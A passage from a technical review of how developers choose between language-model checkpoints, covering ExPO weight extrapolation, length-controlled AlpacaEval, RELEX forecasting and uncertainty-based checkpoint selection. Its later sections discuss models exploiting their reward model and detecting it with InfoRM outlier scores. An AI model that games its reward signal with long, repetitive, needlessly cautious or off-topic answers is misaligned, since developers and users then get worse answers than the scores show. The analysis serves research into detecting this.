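The reweighting may account for only part of these gains. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons would dominate training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one trillionth into 0.97. They also changed the KL penalty in each cycle to measure distance from the latest model instead of the SFT model. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty but the old reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Most of the full method's gain over PPO after one retraining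 therefore came from the new penalty.

Distribution shift makes it harder to choose between versions of a model because it affects them unequally. A reward model trained on the SFT model's answers should be most reliable for early checkpoints and weak blends, and least reliable for late checkpoints and extrapolated models, so its errors don't cancel when a developer compares versions from the two groups.

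A developer could adapt the remedy by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the pooled answers of all the candidates, retraining the reward model on the reweighted data, and scoring every candidate with that model. Ackermann and colleagues did not test this, and reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the comparisons. Those answers need new labels, which Meta collected every week for Llama 2.

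### Versions of one model are harder to rank

The 63 models in JuStRank came from many developers and ranged from weak to strong, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests of language-model judges for relying on such easy pairs, because developers mostly need to compare systems that are close in capability.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If quality and scores are normally distributed across models with a correlation of $r$, then $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$. The best reward model's $\tau$ of 0.82 implies a correlation of 0.96, so the standard deviation of its errors was about 0.29 times that of quality. The table shows what would happen if those errors stayed the same size while the models became more alike.

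| Spread in quality, relative to JuStRank | $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.82 | 91% |
| A quarter | 0.45 | 73% |
| A tenth | 0.21 | 61% |

This is too pessimistic if the errors also shrink. They should shrink for neighbouring checkpoints, because most of the error cancels, but may shrink much less for blends of increasing interpolation strength, because the answers can grow steadily longer.

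The nine copies of Llama that Frick and colleagues trained show how close such versions can be. The best and worst were 44 Arena points apart, so voters would prefer the best about 56% of the time. Neighbours in the ranking were 5.5 points apart on average, so voters would prefer the higher-ranked one 50.8% of the time. The reward models in JuStRank typically misjudged a model's win rate by 8 to 14 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 50% and the best copy's win rate against the worst. Their errors would probably be smaller on copies of a single model, but JuStRank did not measure this.

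Researchers could measure this on the nine copies by scoring their answers with a reward model that played no part in their training, then comparing its ranking with the votes. Each copy's Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could show whether the reward model separates the best copies from the worst, but not whether it correctly orders copies with similar scores.

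## ExPO: choosing how far to extrapolate past the trained model

Zheng and colleagues used a reward model to decide how far to extrapolate, even though distribution shift should make extrapolated models among the hardest versions to score reliably. They call their method ExPO, for model extrapolation, and published the final version in 2025 as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*.

ExPO extends the line from the SFT model's weights $\theta_0$ through those of the preference-trained model, $\theta_1$:

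$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Trying a value of $\alpha$ for a 7-billion-parameter model takes one small GPU, whereas the paper's preference training used eight large ones.

### The first-order argument

Let $\omega(\theta)$ be the true quality of a model with weights $\theta$. Preference training usually changes the weights only a little. In one version of Zephyr-7B, the distance from the SFT model to the DPO model was less than 4% of the distance from the base model to the SFT model. Over a short distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line:

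$$\omega\big(\theta_0 + \gamma(\theta_1-\theta_0)\big) \approx \omega(\theta_0) + \gamma\,\nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ shows that the last product is roughly $\omega(\theta_1)-\omega(\theta_0)$, which is positive if preference training improved the model. Setting $\gamma = 1+\alpha$ then gives

$$\omega(\theta_2) \approx \omega(\theta_1) + \alpha\big[\omega(\theta_1)-\omega(\theta_0)\big]$$

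If training raised quality by 2 points, extrapolating with $\alpha = 0.5$ should add 1 more.

Zheng and colleagues found that the interpolated models' scores rose with $\gamma$ under both of the reward models used for this check, which fits the approximation. But this supports the argument only for strengths between 0 and 1, and ExPO uses strengths above 1.

Because the approximation is linear, it implies that a larger $\alpha$ is always better, so it can't help a developer choose $\alpha$. The argument also requires quality to be still rising at $\theta_1$, which isn't guaranteed by $\theta_1$ being better than $\theta_0$. With the earlier quality curve $as - bs^2$, the trained model is better than the SFT model whenever $a > b$, but extrapolating past it helps only if $a > 2b$.

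An earlier version of the paper describes failures that fit this explanation. Extrapolating from one release to the next did not improve Gemma 7B or OpenChat, another open model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality peaked somewhere between the two releases, since the newer one was not trained from the older. Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT version lowered the reward score, probably because supervised fine-tuning does not optimise for human preference.

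The same algebra applies to any smooth property of a model. If preference training made the answers longer, extrapolation should make them longer still, and if training made a reward model overrate the answers more, extrapolation should increase that error too.

### How the researchers searched for alpha

The development set was 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with preference labels from GPT-4. The researchers kept the $\alpha$ with the highest average score from RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. Each trial took about five minutes.

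In their controlled experiments, they stopped DPO training after 10%, 20% or 40% of the 478 steps in the standard Zephyr recipe, and extrapolated from each checkpoint and from the fully trained model. For the 20% checkpoint, they began with $\alpha = 2$, which scored well above the unextrapolated checkpoint, and $\alpha = 4$, which scored below it. They then tried 1 and 3, which both scored lower than 2, and finally 2.5, which scored higher than 2.

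The best strengths were 8.0, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.3 for the checkpoints at 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of training. Less training changes the weights less, which leaves more room to amplify the change. If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, reaching the fully trained model would have required $\alpha = 9$ from the 10% checkpoint, 4 from the 20% checkpoint and 1.5 from the 40% checkpoint. The search selected a smaller strength than this in all three cases.

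Extrapolating too far made the models write gibberish or fail to stop. The reward model penalised such answers, so the search could detect a severe failure. But the best strength can be very close to one that makes the model worse. For the 40% checkpoint, $\alpha = 0.5$ scored highest and $\alpha = 0.6$ scored worse than no extrapolation. A developer would be safer with 0.4 in this case, even though it scored slightly lower than 0.5.

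### AlpacaEval and length control

The researchers tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

This win rate is easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own usual answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

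$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(u + v\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L}{s}\Big) + w\,d_x\right)$$

Here $L$ is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline. The regression estimates $u$, $v$ and $w$ separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so very large length differences have little more effect than large ones. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set $L$ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

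Suppose $u = -1$ and $v = 0.8$, the tested model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, and the instruction term is zero. The raw win rate is then $\sigma(-1 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or 40%. Removing the length term lowers it to $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

Length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). The correction doesn't remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists, and it can take away credit for extra length that readers would find useful. Some sensitivity to length also remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length it was told to aim for.

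### Reward and win rate in the controlled runs

The table gives results before and after extrapolation. The gains in brackets were calculated before rounding.

| Share of training | $\alpha$ | Reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.97 → 6.57 (+2.60) | 5.9% → 17.9% (+12.0) | 10.4% → 16.3% (+5.8) |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.70 → 6.95 (+2.25) | 8.6% → 22.7% (+14.2) | 12.9% → 21.3% (+8.4) |
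| 40% | 0.5 | 5.77 → 6.75 (+0.98) | 12.1% → 17.7% (+5.6) | 14.6% → 16.6% (+2.0) |
| 100% | 0.3 | 6.16 → 6.52 (+0.36) | 14.7% → 18.0% (+3.3) | 17.3% → 20.2% (+2.8) |

Extrapolation improved every checkpoint on every measure. The best result came from the 20% checkpoint, which after extrapolation beat the fully trained model by 4 points of length-controlled win rate. Training it and searching for $\alpha$ took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for full training.

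The first-order argument correctly predicted the direction of the change in reward but overestimated its size. The SFT model's reward was 3.42, so full training had added 2.74 points, and extrapolating with $\alpha = 0.3$ should have added another 0.82. It actually added 0.36, or 44% of that. The other three checkpoints gained 59%, 70% and 83% of the predicted amounts.

The rewards in the table are for answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, which were not used to choose $\alpha$. On the development set, the gains for the first three checkpoints were 2.23, 1.71 and 0.50. All three gains were larger on AlpacaEval, so there is no sign that the search overfitted $\alpha$ to the development set. However, the reward model's systematic errors would still affect the AlpacaEval scores.

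The runs rank differently by gain in reward than by gain in length-controlled win rate. Reward rose most for the 10% checkpoint, then 20%, 40% and 100%. Length-controlled win rate rose most for the 20% checkpoint, then 10%, 100% and 40%. One point of reward corresponded to about 2 points of win rate at 40% of training and nearly 8 at 100%. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the difference between gains of 2.0 and 2.8 could easily be chance.

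Comparing final scores is more relevant to choosing a version. The nine versions, including the SFT model, form 36 pairs, and reward and length-controlled win rate put 32 of them in the same order. In each of the other four, reward ranked the extrapolated 10% or 40% checkpoint above a fully trained model, with or without extrapolation. For instance, a developer choosing by reward would have picked the extrapolated 40% checkpoint over the extrapolated fully trained model, by 6.75 to 6.52, and lost 3.6 points of length-controlled win rate.

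Reward agreed more closely with the raw win rate, which comes from the GPT-4 judge without the correction for length. The two ordered 33 of the 36 pairs of versions the same way, and in the other three the raw win rates differed by at most 0.3 points. The larger disagreements appeared only after the correction, as would happen if the reward model and the GPT-4 judge shared a length bias.

### Results for twelve public models

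The researchers also applied ExPO to twelve models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, that other developers had already trained. For these, they searched only extrapolation strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7% → 10.6% | 10.0% → 13.6% |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 10.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% |
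| starling-7b-alpha | 0.2 | 15.0% → 18.2% | 18.3% → 19.5% |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% |
| snorkel-7b-iter | 0.3 | 24.7% → 28.8% | 24.0% → 26.4% |
| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.5 | 3.8% → 5.2% | 4.0% → 4.3% |
| internlm2-7b | 0.5 | 20.5% → 28.1% | 18.3% → 22.7% |
| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% |
| tulu2-7b | 0.5 | 8.5% → 11.5% | 10.2% → 11.7% |
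| tulu2-13b | 0.5 | 11.2% → 15.6% | 15.5% → 17.6% |
| tulu2-70b | 0.5 | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% |

Most of the length-controlled gains are too small to be convincing individually. But all twelve are positive, which would happen only once in 4,096 times if gains and losses were equally likely. The true odds are less extreme because the models answered the same instructions and some are closely related. Scores on MT-Bench also rose, by up to 0.37 points out of 10. However, the method failed on another public model, Storm-7B, which collapsed at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest strength in the search.

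The average gain was 4.4 points in raw win rate but only 2.1 points, about half as much, after length control. The two gains differed most for internlm2-20b, which gained 10.1 points raw and 2.4 length-controlled. Its raw win rate was already 11 points above its length-controlled one before extrapolation, which suggests that long answers were helping it win comparisons. Extrapolation widened the difference to 19 points.

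For seven of the twelve models, the chosen $\alpha$ was 0.5, the largest value the researchers tried. The search therefore did not show where the reward score peaks, and the score might have kept rising at larger values. The researchers had based the limit on the 40% checkpoint, where 0.6 failed, rather than on these models.

The limit may have reduced over-optimisation. The seven models at 0.5 gained an average of 5.3 points in raw win rate and 2.3 after length control, while the other five gained 3.1 and 2.0. Larger strengths went with much bigger raw gains but hardly any extra length-controlled gain. This is weak evidence, because the two groups contain different models. A direct test would run AlpacaEval on the same model at several strengths. The published results cover only the strength that the reward model chose, so they show that extrapolating was better than not extrapolating, but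 not that the reward model found the best strength.

### Gains on the score that chose alpha

Zheng and colleagues also tested models trained from two different SFT models with seven other preference-training algorithms, including IPO, SLiC and KTO. For these they report only the gain in RM-Mistral-7B score on the 1,000 development prompts, the same scorer and prompts they used to select $\alpha$.

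This way of reporting can't show a loss, because each entry gives either the improvement at the best strength or "N/A" if even $\alpha = 0.1$ fails to raise the score. Marking the failures is more informative than omitting them, but readers can't tell whether extrapolation did slight or severe damage in those cases.

Some of the reported gains are as small as 0.02. Under the assumptions of the earlier noise calculation, the best of five equally good versions would appear 0.04 to 0.07 points better by luck, so a gain of 0.02 is not evidence of improvement. The first gains in the controlled runs are far too large for luck to explain. To test the small gains, the researchers could have fixed $\alpha$ and then scored both models on another 1,000 prompts, which would have taken about ten minutes per model.

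The same weakness affects their answer to a question about fairness. ExPO uses the development prompts to choose $\alpha$, while the models it is compared with get no benefit from them. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers therefore gave the unextrapolated models further training on the development set, including its preference labels, and scored them on the same prompts:

| Share of training data | Original reward | After further training | With ExPO |
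|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 3.33 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

This rules out the extra 1,000 labelled prompts as the explanation for the gains. But the comparison still favours ExPO, because its strength was chosen to give the highest RM-Mistral-7B score, while the further training did not optimise that score. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary training whose settings were chosen using the same scorer. The researchers came close to this when they trained on 20% of the data with higher learning rates or for more epochs. Both changes raised the reward, but neither matched ExPO with the original settings.

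### Signs that the score was misleading

In another experiment, the researchers trained some models on randomly chosen comparisons and others on comparisons biased towards longer preferred answers. The table shows average scores and lengths on the development set.

| Training data | Reward before ExPO | Tokens before | $\alpha$ | Reward after | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 3.59 | 262 | 8.0 | 5.82 | 541 |
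| 10%, length-biased | 4.62 | 770 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20%, random | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| 20%, length-biased | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40%, random | 5.30 | 407 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 594 |
| 40%, length-biased | 4.90 | 671 | none | – | – |

Before extrapolation, a developer choosing between the two 10% models by reward would have kept the length-biased one, whose answers were almost three times as long. But extrapolating it added only 0.07 points, compared with 2.23 for the model trained on random data. This is probably because training had changed its weights mostly in ways that made answers longer, and extrapolation amplified that change. A developer could check for this by extrapolating with a small $\alpha$. If the answers get much longer but don't score higher, training has probably taught the model to be wordy.

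The models with the longest answers did not score highest, so length alone did not determine the reward-model score. But the three models trained on random data gave answers of very similar length, from 541 to 594 tokens, although their $\alpha$ ranged from 0.5 to 8. The preferred answers in the UltraFeedback training set averaged only 319 tokens. The search may have selected $\alpha$ for producing the length that RM-Mistral-7B scores highest as much as for producing the best answers. Answers of that length may also really have been better, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

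A model's preference score can also rise while its other abilities decline. Extrapolation raised the AlpacaEval scores of both llama3-8b-iter and tulu2-70b. But an earlier version of the paper reports that it lowered their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67.3% to 59.6% for llama3-8b-iter and from 62.6% to 59.4% for tulu2-70b. Of the twelve models, six lost accuracy on GSM8K and six gained.

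The two Zephyr models improved the most, which is hard to reconcile with the first-order argument. Zephyr-7b-beta went from 11.4% to 27.3% with $\alpha$ at only 0.1. A tenth of the original change in weights seems too small to add that much mathematical ability. The extrapolated model may instead have formatted its answers in a way that the automatic grader recognised more often. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to misconceptions, improved for all twelve models.

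Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ExPO can amplify an "alignment tax", the loss of abilities as a side effect of preference training. They found that the additional loss was usually smaller for the fully trained public models than for the partly trained checkpoints. Adding a few hundred mathematics problems to the search would have revealed the drop for llama3-8b-iter with little extra work.

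### How independent the scorer was

Scoring candidates with a reward model that was not used to train them guards against quirks that reinforcement learning has exploited in the training reward model. This helps less when the candidates were trained with DPO, as most of these were, because their errors come largely from the preference data, and a scorer trained on the same data may have learned the same errors.

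RM-Mistral-7B was trained on much of the same data. Its training mixture included 267,416 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training data for the controlled runs and the prompts for the search. The mixture may have included the development prompts, since the selection procedure did not require the reward model's developer to exclude them. However, the reward model had not been trained on the extrapolated models' answers to those prompts.

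The scorer was also built on a Mistral model, like the Zephyr and Snorkel models. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a scorer with a different base would have been a better check, although they compared reward models with one another, not with the models being judged.

The final judge was not fully independent of the reward model either. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval, so the reward model had partly learned to match the judgments of an earlier version of the judge. Agreement between the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

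Both also measurably favoured longer answers. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested the ten top-ranked reward models of one common type on RewardBench. They told the same chat models to be brief or detailed and measured how much each reward model's win rates shifted. They also checked whether each reward model avoided choosing the longer answer in 17 test pairs. Eight of the ten, including RM-Mistral-7B, were strongly biased towards length.

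Another of the eight was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which Zheng and colleagues had used as a second scorer to check interpolated models. It is based on a Llama 3 model rather than a Mistral one, but its model card, *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, links to the same training code that produced RM-Mistral-7B. The two reward models' agreement on interpolated models is therefore weak evidence against a length bias.

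Similar problems were common in preference training at the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model trained over three rounds with another reward model, UltraRM-13B. The trained model won 30.49% of AlpacaEval comparisons without length control and 24.17% with it, and the researchers suspected that the reward model favoured longer answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes the training of llama3-8b-iter, also reports significant length bias in early experiments.

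Huang and colleagues offer a correction that developers can apply before choosing a version. They plot reward against length for a large set of scored answers, fit a smooth curve, and subtract the curve's value from each score:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(\text{length of } y)$$

Suppose a version raises the average reward by 1.7 while its answers grow from about 300 tokens to about 560. If the curve is 0.8 higher at 560 tokens than at 300, the corrected gain is about 0.9. The method needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

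For RM-Mistral-7B, the correction reduced the variation in win rates between brief and detailed prompting to 10.5%, versus 20.5% with a fixed penalty per character. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to create DPO training data. Compared with uncorrected scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

The correction assumes that true quality is unrelated to length in the data used to fit the curve. A search over $\alpha$ can break this assumption. If moderate extrapolation both improves and lengthens answers, a correction fitted to all the candidates' answers will remove some of the improvement as length bias. Fitting the curve only to the unextrapolated model's answers would avoid this, but they might include too few long answers to fit it well. The safest approach is to calculate both the original and corrected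 averages and, if the top candidate differs between them, have people compare the two candidates.

AlpacaEval's length control was therefore the most valuable safeguard in the ExPO study, because it exposed an error the scorer and judge shared. The remaining sensitivity to length can't easily explain most of the improvement in the controlled runs at 10% and 20% of training. The gains of 1 or 2 points for several public models are less certain.

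### Later tests and automatic choices of strength

Zheng and colleagues list ExPO's reliance on an external reward model as a limitation, and suggest that future methods might choose $\alpha$ using only the two original models. They also note that ExPO applies the same strength to every part of the network, that its theoretical basis is still simple, and that few developers publish both the SFT and the preference-trained weights needed to test it.

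In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ExPO on mathematics models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct. They extrapolated from checkpoints 15% or 20% of the way through training and compared ExPO with their own method, RELEX. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

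| Model | Base model | ExPO | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2% | 39.8% | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8% | 41.7% | 46.2% | 47.1% |

ExPO came close to full training on the smallest model but fell 5.4 points short on the largest. The comparison leaves out the accuracy of the early checkpoints before extrapolation, so it doesn't show how much ExPO added to them.

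RELEX replaces the search over $\alpha$ with a forecast. It uses every checkpoint from the start of training and finds, for each block of weights, the single direction that accounts for most of the change. Wei and colleagues found that the distance moved along this direction grew almost linearly with the number of steps. RELEX fits a line to that distance and extends it to predict the weights at a later step. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but looser pattern in individual weights across several model families and algorithms.

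A developer using RELEX chooses a target step instead of $\alpha$. If full training would last 500 steps, 500 is a natural target, and choosing it doesn't require a reward score. But the developer still has to decide how many early checkpoints to use, and a poor choice can lower accuracy substantially when extrapolating far. The next table shows accuracy on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

| Model | Steps observed | Forecast to step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
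|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 75 | 85.6% | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 75 | 87.0% | 78.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps made long forecasts much better for one model and much worse for the other. The researchers conclude that developers must test the settings for each model family. For the two smaller models, the main results use 75 observed steps, the best of the four settings they compared on the MATH test at step 500. If they picked that setting after seeing the test results, RELEX's lead over ExPO may be slightly inflated.

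*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extrapolates from a base model through its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version. It reports improved models, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of extrapolation lowered the reward score. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and measures of quality. *Extrapolation Merging* also merges extrapolated models with one another, and reports that this is more reliable than other ways of merging.

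Extrapolation can also bring out behaviour that a developer was not looking for. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, then multiplied the change in weights by increasing factors. When set to answer directly, the scaled models began to produce the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although no such block had been opened, and their accuracy approached that of the reasoning mode. Training had apparently moved the model towards its existing reasoning mode, and scaling made this visible. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, partly because they explored the scaling factors and measured accuracy on the same 90 competition problems.

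## Uncertainty-based selection and early stopping in reinforcement learning

ExPO creates extra candidates from finished models, but a reinforcement learning run already produces many, because developers save checkpoints throughout. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because quality can rise and then fall as the model learns to exploit its reward, as in Gao and colleagues' gold-score curves. Scores also swing between neighbouring checkpoints.

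*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such swings in the two runs that produced GitHub's code-editing models. The developers tested checkpoints on 19 tasks. Every checkpoint passed at least 14, and each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that passed at least 18. They shipped a top-scoring checkpoint from each run. A checkpoint with a true pass rate of 90% would pass 18 or more tasks about 42% of the time. The unbroken stretches are therefore better evidence of quality than any single top score, and 19 tasks are too few to show which checkpoint within a stretch is best.

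*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±16.3 percentage points for a test with 36 questions, ±9.8 for 100 and ±4.4 for 500. It advises developers never to choose a checkpoint using a test with fewer than 500 questions. The margins apply to a single score near 50%. Correlation between checkpoints' scores reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them.

### Learned rewards and rewards checked by rule

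The learned reward in RLHF contains systematic error. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids most of this error by checking answers with a program, although the program can still mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The scores still contain sampling noise, so the highest-scoring checkpoint tends to look better than it is.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) gives an example from robotics, where success is also easy to check. The researchers retrained a robot-control model on recorded attempts at a task and chose the checkpoint that succeeded in 24 of 36 trials. On new layouts it succeeded in 18 of 36, while the two neighbouring checkpoints succeeded in 20 and 21. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the recorded attempts used the same layouts as the selection trials. The researchers reported the 18 and declined to switch to the better neighbour,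 which would have meant selecting on the test set.

### Scoring checkpoints on the hardest training questions

A validation set costs extra computation at every checkpoint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using records that training produces anyway. In their experiments the model writes eight answers to each training question, and the log stores every answer's reward and the probability of each token. Their method scores a checkpoint in four steps:

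1. Collect the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty about each answer $y$ of $T$ tokens as $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and average this over the eight answers to each question.
3. Keep the $p$% of questions with the highest uncertainty, for example 3%.
4. Average the rewards on those questions.

The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest result. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% has an uncertainty of 0.34, and lower probabilities would give a higher uncertainty. The invented example below uses four questions per checkpoint and keeps the two with the most uncertain answers.

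| | Checkpoint A: uncertainty | A: reward | Checkpoint B: uncertainty | B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Question 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Question 4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Average of all four | | 0.69 | | 0.69 |
| Average of the hardest two | | 0.38 | | 0.56 |

The plain average doesn't distinguish the two checkpoints, but the method ranks checkpoint B higher. Nguyen and colleagues argue that progress on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones.

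The score is based on few questions. With eight questions per step, a window of 100 steps covers 800, and the hardest 3% are only 24. Different checkpoints are also scored on different questions, so one may do better because its questions were easier. The researchers report that a window of 10 steps worked about as well for their smallest model, although 3% of 80 questions is only two or three. Perhaps the signal is very strong, but the test may also have been too noisy to tell the settings apart.

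They tested the method on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, each trained on three sets of mathematics questions. Each of the nine combinations of model and training set had three runs with different random seeds and ten checkpoints per run. The method came first or tied for first in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 comparisons for each training set, respectively. The table averages the results over all nine combinations.

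| Benchmark | Last checkpoint | Chosen by validation reward | Chosen by uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 38.2% | 39.1% |
| Minerva Math | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 20.4% | 19.8% | 23.1% |

The average gain over the last checkpoint is 1.2 points, but most of it comes from MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Nguyen and colleagues chose $p$ for each combination by its accuracy on MATH-500, so selection bias probably inflates the gain on that benchmark. AMC 2023 is the smallest benchmark, with 50 problems by their count. The average gain on the other two benchmarks is 0.2 points, which is weak evidence for the method, and the method was tested only on very small models.

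Choosing a checkpoint by validation reward did no better than keeping the last one. The validation questions came from the same sources as the training data, and the test benchmarks were mostly harder, so this doesn't show that a well-matched validation set would fail.

The method takes its scores from the training reward, which is reasonable when a program checks the answers. If the reward came from a reward model that the language model had learned to exploit, answers that exploit it would raise the checkpoint's score.

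### Looking for unusual answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to detect exploitation from the answers themselves. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from that list. Its training combines the usual preference loss with a penalty on the amount of information in the list, so the list should keep only what matters for preference.

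To monitor a run, the researchers compute these lists for a sample of answers from the SFT model and find their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. For each new answer with list $s$, they then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the SFT model's answers vary little. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer that differs from the mean by 3 in only the first number has $d^2 = 2.25$, while one that differs by 3 in only the second has $d^2 = 36$.

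If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an SFT answer would lie at least that far out. In the example, this chance is 32% for the first answer and about 1 in 66 million for the second. The detector flags answers for which this chance is below 1%. The share of answers it flags, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), should be about 1% for the SFT model.

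Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as exploitative if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These answers lay far from the SFT answers, while most others lay close. During training with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The win rate against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4, also fell in the later stages. The internal representations have to come from InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations did not reliably match the exploitative answers.

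The detector measures novelty, so it could also flag a real improvement that the SFT model never produced. It would miss an overrated habit that the SFT model already had, like the one Wahi's scorer B rewards. It might also miss gradual changes within the SFT model's normal range, such as moderately longer answers.

The researchers then used MOP to stop a Llama 2 7B training run early. The stopped model had a higher win rate than both the full run and a run with a KL penalty, on both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful prompts. They had chosen the penalty's weight from eight candidates, so the KL run was not a weak baseline. But they don't give the MOP level at which they stopped, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

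The choice of prompts may also favour early stopping. The main experiments compare a model trained with InfoRM against models trained with an ordinary reward model, with and without the KL penalty. In the table, ties count as half a win, and a lower figure means a stronger opponent.

| Prompts | InfoRM's win rate against the run without a penalty | Against the run with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 72% | 77% |
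| AlpacaFarm | 70% | 63% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 78% | 53% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 79% | 58% |

The penalty helped most on the two safety datasets, Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. The early-stopping test covers only the other two datasets, where the penalty helped a little or did harm. Early stopping may still beat the penalty on safety prompts, but Miao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

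### Stopping when downstream scores fall

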